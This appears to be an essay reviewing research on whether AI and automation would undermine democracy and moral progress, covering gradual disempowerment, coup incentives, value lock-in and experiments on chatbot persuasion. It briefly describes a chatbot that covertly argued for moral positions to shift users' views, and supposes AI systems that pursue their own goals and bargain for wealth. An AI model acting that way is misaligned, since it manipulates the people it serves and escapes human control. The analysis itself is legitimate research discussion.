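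These examples show that such a trend can end, but not how likely that is. Garfinkel himself notes that Christianity and Islam have kept their gains for far longer. Without a count of how many two-century trends lasted and how many reversed, history gives only a rough starting estimate.

His economic argument builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's later work. Landowners had good reason to fear democracy, because voters could easily divide up their estates. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere. Industrial employers also gained from public schools. Crowded cities and mass armies made it dangerous to refuse reform.

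Automation could reverse this. Owners would gain nothing from educating workers they didn't need, and strikes and draft resistance would be useless. Most people might live on welfare payments and demand more, since the rich would obviously not have earned their wealth by working. Garfinkel suggests that democracy may have flourished only between industrialisation and automation.

The political scientist Carles Boix is less pessimistic about rich countries. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), he argues that growth makes the wealthy more willing to accept taxes, because each extra dollar matters less to them. He also expects elections to push politicians to respond to people who lose out. He worries more about poorer countries, because companies with robots may have no reason to build factories where labour is cheap.

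In their 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a wider process in which people lose control without any AI seizing power. Companies replace workers and then managers with AI. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to represent citizens. AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. Each loss makes the others worse, for example when AI companies use their profits to influence laws and public opinion and then become even richer.

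*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the people running the leading states and AI companies would keep their power unless AI systems pursued goals of their own. The values of those few people would then shape the future. If nobody was in control, competition would decide which values spread, but ordinary people would have lost their leverage in either case.

Kulveit and colleagues may also underestimate resistance. Jedlička (2026) complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that their scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and that it describes a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, possibly well before the most powerful AI arrives. If the bargaining explanation is right, workers who expect to lose their leverage have good reason to use it while they have it. They could demand shares in AI companies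 or new constitutional rights, but somebody would still have to enforce those promises after the workers had lost the power to strike.

The most systematic version of the pessimistic case is a literature review, von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026). It identifies three conditions that led elites to share power and three advantages that helped democracies last, and asks what automation would do to each:

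| What supported democracy | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|
| Falling inequality | A few people may own most of the AI |
| Need for mass armies | Drones replace many soldiers |
| Need for educated workers | Demand falls, though AI developers still compete for talent |
| Faster growth and innovation | AI can innovate under any kind of government |
| Success in war | Machines don't have to be motivated, and autocrats may deploy them with fewer scruples |
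| Better use of information | AI helps central governments process far more data |

Von Knebel thinks democracies are most likely to lose the last of these advantages. Goldstein and Salib give a reason to doubt this. Much of the information an economy needs is in people's heads, and they reveal it only when they choose between real products at real prices. A powerful computer can process that information, but people still have to make the choices that reveal it.

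Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson, von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites shared power, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is a weak test because the threat depended on how much damage people could do, and they could do a lot without being heavily armed. The Swing rioters frightened English voters with fire and sledgehammers. If von Knebel is right, replacing soldiers and workers with AI would threaten democracy more than better riot control would.

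### When a revolt is worth nothing

In the earlier example of voting reform, the rich made no concessions when the poor had nothing to gain from a revolt. Automated police that could stop any uprising would put everyone without the vote in the same position as the poor in that example.

Citizens of democracies already have the vote, however, so the rich would have to take it away. As an illustration, suppose they would gain 100 by ending all future transfers but would lose 400 if a coup failed. A coup is then worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 80%, which depends on who would carry it out:

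| Who would carry out the coup | Chance of success | Average gain to the plotters |
|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers, many of whom may refuse | 50% | −150 |
| Machines that obey whoever commands them | 90% | +50 |
| Machines that refuse unlawful orders | 20% | −300 |

A popular revolt poses no threat in any of the three cases, yet the vote is safe in two of them. Voting rights can therefore outlast the threat of revolt that won them, as long as the people or machines with the weapons won't help abolish those rights.

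The example makes democracy look safer than it may be, because rulers can undermine it without a coup. They can weaken courts, newspapers and election officials one at a time, as Chávez did in Venezuela, and stop whenever the risk grows too high.

### The reply that liberal institutions can adapt

Goldstein and Salib think the pessimists ignore what voters would do. If AI took most jobs, a large majority would want the government to tax AI income and distribute the revenue. The recipients would still be the economy's main customers, so companies would keep making what people want.

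This is plausible where elections work and governments can collect the tax. Data centres are hard to move once built, but a company can copy its models to another country in hours. In Boix's theory, wealth that can escape taxation makes its owners more willing to accept democracy. But it also leaves voters with less to redistribute, so they might keep the vote and gain little from it.

Goldstein and Salib next argue that a state living on AI taxes, unlike an oil state, would depend on the cooperation of private owners. Owners could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike today. If the government shared the proceeds widely, more people could buy a stake in AI, and the state would come to depend on a broad group of citizens.

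They are right that private ownership would limit rulers, but if a few people owned most AI systems, those few would have the leverage. Wide ownership would help less than it seems to, because shareholders can't simply withhold their own labour as striking workers do. They rely on courts and company managers to carry out their wishes. A government that could ignore the courts could seize the machines and keep them running.

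Goldstein and Salib argue that even if one company owned all the AI, a democratic leader would still need a majority to stay in office. The easiest way to win that majority would be to tax, regulate or expropriate the company and spend the proceeds on voters. This arrangement could last because the company's owners would be a tiny minority.

That argument assumes that a leader who loses an election leaves office, which is the point in dispute. Today officials, judges, police and soldiers ensure this, partly by refusing to work for someone who has lost. If AI did most of their jobs, whether the leader left would depend on whose instructions the systems followed. Expropriation might also not be so easy if the owner were rich enough to influence the news, or if the government ran its administration on one company's systems.

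The record offers little evidence on whether existing voting rights would remain effective, since no democracy in Wiens and colleagues' data depended heavily on resource income. But in the V-Dem data, many elected leaders weaken democracy even while they still need workers and soldiers. Habit and law will probably protect voting rights for some years after automation, but nobody has evidence that they would do so for generations.

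Goldstein and Salib also doubt that rulers would stop fearing revolt, because new technology might give small groups cheap, highly destructive weapons and AI systems with their own goals might demand a share of the wealth. Neither possibility is very reassuring, since rulers could respond to the weapons with more surveillance, and AI systems that bargained well would win concessions for themselves, not necessarily for people.

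Human work might also keep its value. Even if AI could do every job better than people, it might earn more by specializing in some jobs, which would leave other well-paid work for people. Some customers may prefer a human nurse or musician. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that wages could fall if people and AI systems competed for scarce resources such as energy or land.

High pay would not restore workers' leverage, though. Nineteenth-century miners had leverage because a strike stopped the mine. Suppose instead that a person earns 100 for a job that an AI could take over by giving up other work worth 110. If that person went on strike, the employer could replace them at an extra cost of 10.

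### Whether moral argument would continue

MacAskill worries that people may avoid moral arguments that would require them to give something up. Goldstein and Salib answer that a group that refuses to talk to outsiders misses out on trade and ideas, and that a group that tries to spread its views has to listen to objections. If open discussion favours true beliefs over merely catchy ones, societies that take part in it should improve and do better than those that don't.

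The argument works best where people must deal with one another directly, and AI could make isolation much easier. A closed community could have AI agents handle its trade and research and filter out unwelcome opinions. Experiments on persuasion also cast doubt on the assumption that open discussion favours the truth, since the most persuasive AI models in the British study made more false claims.

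Goldstein and Salib do not ultimately rely on moral progress. They argue that markets and elections serve people's welfare even when everyone is selfish, so liberal institutions would be worth keeping even if values never improved again. This is a reasonable defence of those institutions, but it gives no reason to expect better values. Selfish voters and customers look after their own interests, not those of animals, which have no votes or money.

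### Advice, abundance and patience

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three ways advanced AI might improve values without any bargaining. They give each some weight, but not much.

AI advisers are the best hope for the truth-tracking explanation. They could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which cause a good deal of moral disagreement. They could also find arguments nobody has thought of, and even simulate how a person's views would change over millions of years of reflection.

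But people may not ask for this sort of advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it, and most people might use AI in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone buying their partner a birthday present. After years of reflection, the person might conclude that a stranger's needs mattered just as much, but few people would return the present because of what their future self might think.

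Those who did reflect might not agree. People whose views are similar after a little reflection could come to disagree widely after much more of it. If moral realism is true, the correct view may seem so strange that people refuse to act on it. There is little reason to expect people who start with different values and different ideas of good reasoning to reach the same conclusions if antirealism is true.

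Abundance might make people more generous, because a second house adds less to someone's life than the first, while helping a thousandth stranger does as much good as helping the first. Someone who wants to spend at most $1 million a year on themselves and give away the rest would give nothing on an income of $100,000, half on $2 million, and 99% on $100 million.

Today's billionaires give away little of what their wealth could earn. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. New technology may also give people new ways to spend money on themselves, such as living much longer. And people who run out of selfish uses for their wealth may spend it on shrines or a mistaken ideology.

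Patience could also help. People who care about future generations may save more, so their share of the world's wealth should grow. Suppose patient people start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest all of a 5% annual return, while everyone else spends part of their return and grows richer by 3% a year. The patient people would own half of all wealth after about 240 years.

That may be too late if people make the most important decisions about AI in the next few decades. Patience also has no particular connection with good values, since a dynasty that wants to rule forever would save as carefully as a charity.

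### Whether AI could freeze present views

AI systems learn from what people have written, and companies then train them to follow chosen principles. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that any fixed choice of morality "freezes a contingent moral snapshot" and presents it as universal. An AI trained on the writings of 1700 would probably have treated slavery as normal. If people had relied on it for moral advice, abolitionists like Benjamin Lay would have found it even harder to persuade them that slavery was wrong.

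Some features of current models make this worry reasonable. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated AI moral advice at least as highly as that of professional ethicists. It also cites work suggesting that training mainly on English text skews models toward Western values. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that larger models are converging on a shared moral profile, although size may only make each model more consistent.

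*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that could make matters worse. An AI learns people's opinions and repeats them. People take the AI for an independent source and become more confident in those opinions. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, so the same evidence counts repeatedly.

The mathematical model multiplies three numbers: the number of people using the AI, the weight it gives each person's belief, and the weight each person gives its answer. The product is how strongly an opinion returns after one trip from people to the AI and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, it is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25, so the returning opinion fades and people eventually learn the truth from their own observations. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so the opinion grows fourfold on each trip and overwhelms new evidence, and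 the group becomes certain of something false.

In the model, people never talk to one another or realise that the AI is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust an opinion less when it comes from a huge crowd, which the model leaves out. In their simulation with 100 AI agents standing in for people, opinions on all four topics moved to an extreme. The simulation shows how such a loop could work but gives little evidence of how people would behave.

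Qiu and colleagues also examined about a year of ChatGPT conversations with 167,062 users. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages narrowed over time among users of GPT-4 but widened among users of GPT-3.5. It also tended to narrow after a switch to a new model version. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call this early evidence. The models are now old, and people who bring a narrower range of subjects to a chatbot don't necessarily agree more about them.

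More recent experiments suggest that AI can change people's values as well as preserve them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. These participants then gave more weight to personal goals such as success, and less to their ties with others, than participants who read a fixed AI-written text. The difference had nearly disappeared by the next task, and the participants' values and advice did not become measurably more alike.

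A chatbot that tries to persuade may have more lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people discuss examples of bad behaviour with a chatbot that secretly argued for a stricter or a more lenient view. On a nine-point scale of wrongness, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Both changes remained two weeks later.

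The study was small, and the chatbot nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time, though Teng and colleagues say they ruled out this explanation. If the result holds up, the larger danger is that whoever controls the AI could push moral opinion in any direction they liked.

Biased advice from AI would not be enough to lock in values permanently, because companies replace their models often and people who disagree with one can use another. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in a 2022 report that advanced AI could preserve an institution's values almost indefinitely, because AI systems can keep exact records of its goals and don't die or retire. But the institution would also need military and economic power that nobody could challenge. Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution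 has ever had such power, and that elections and divided government exist to prevent it. Lock-in is therefore most likely if those safeguards fail first.

### Early observations that would favour each explanation

Countries and industries will automate at different speeds, which will make it easier to tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | What would favour it | What would count against it |
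|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Groups lose benefits and legal protection soon after employers and armies stop needing them | They keep or gain rights for decades without leverage |
| Selection | Governments copy the laws of whichever states lead in AI, liberal or not | Countries keep their own values despite falling behind |
| Wealth | Tolerance rises where people share the gains, even as jobs disappear | People grow richer and safer but no more tolerant |
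| Truth-tracking | People using AI systems with different training reach similar views and make sacrifices for them | Their views follow whatever each system favours |
| Contingency | Similar countries go different ways after a close election or one leader's decision | Similar countries change alike whoever governs |

The most useful comparisons would be between places with similar incomes but different amounts of automation. These would separate the effects of wealth from those of bargaining power more cleanly than comparisons based on oil wealth do. Researchers would also have to track attitudes and institutions separately, because the two can move in different directions. American support for same-sex marriage rose for two decades after workers' share of income began to fall, while American democracy scores later dropped.

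Evidence about truth-tracking could come much sooner. Researchers could randomly assign people in several countries to use AI systems that question their reasoning without arguing for a conclusion, then follow them for years. If people with different starting views moved toward the same position, and gave up something they valued because of it, that would be better evidence than any opinion trend. The study would need systems from several developers, since agreement among users of a single model might only reflect its training.

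Bargaining will take longer to test, because laws change slowly. One early sign would be how governments design automated police and armies. If legislatures require these systems to refuse unlawful orders, and let courts and opposition parties inspect them, voters will keep some protection after they lose the power to strike or revolt. If the systems obey only the head of government, that protection could disappear while elections are still being held.
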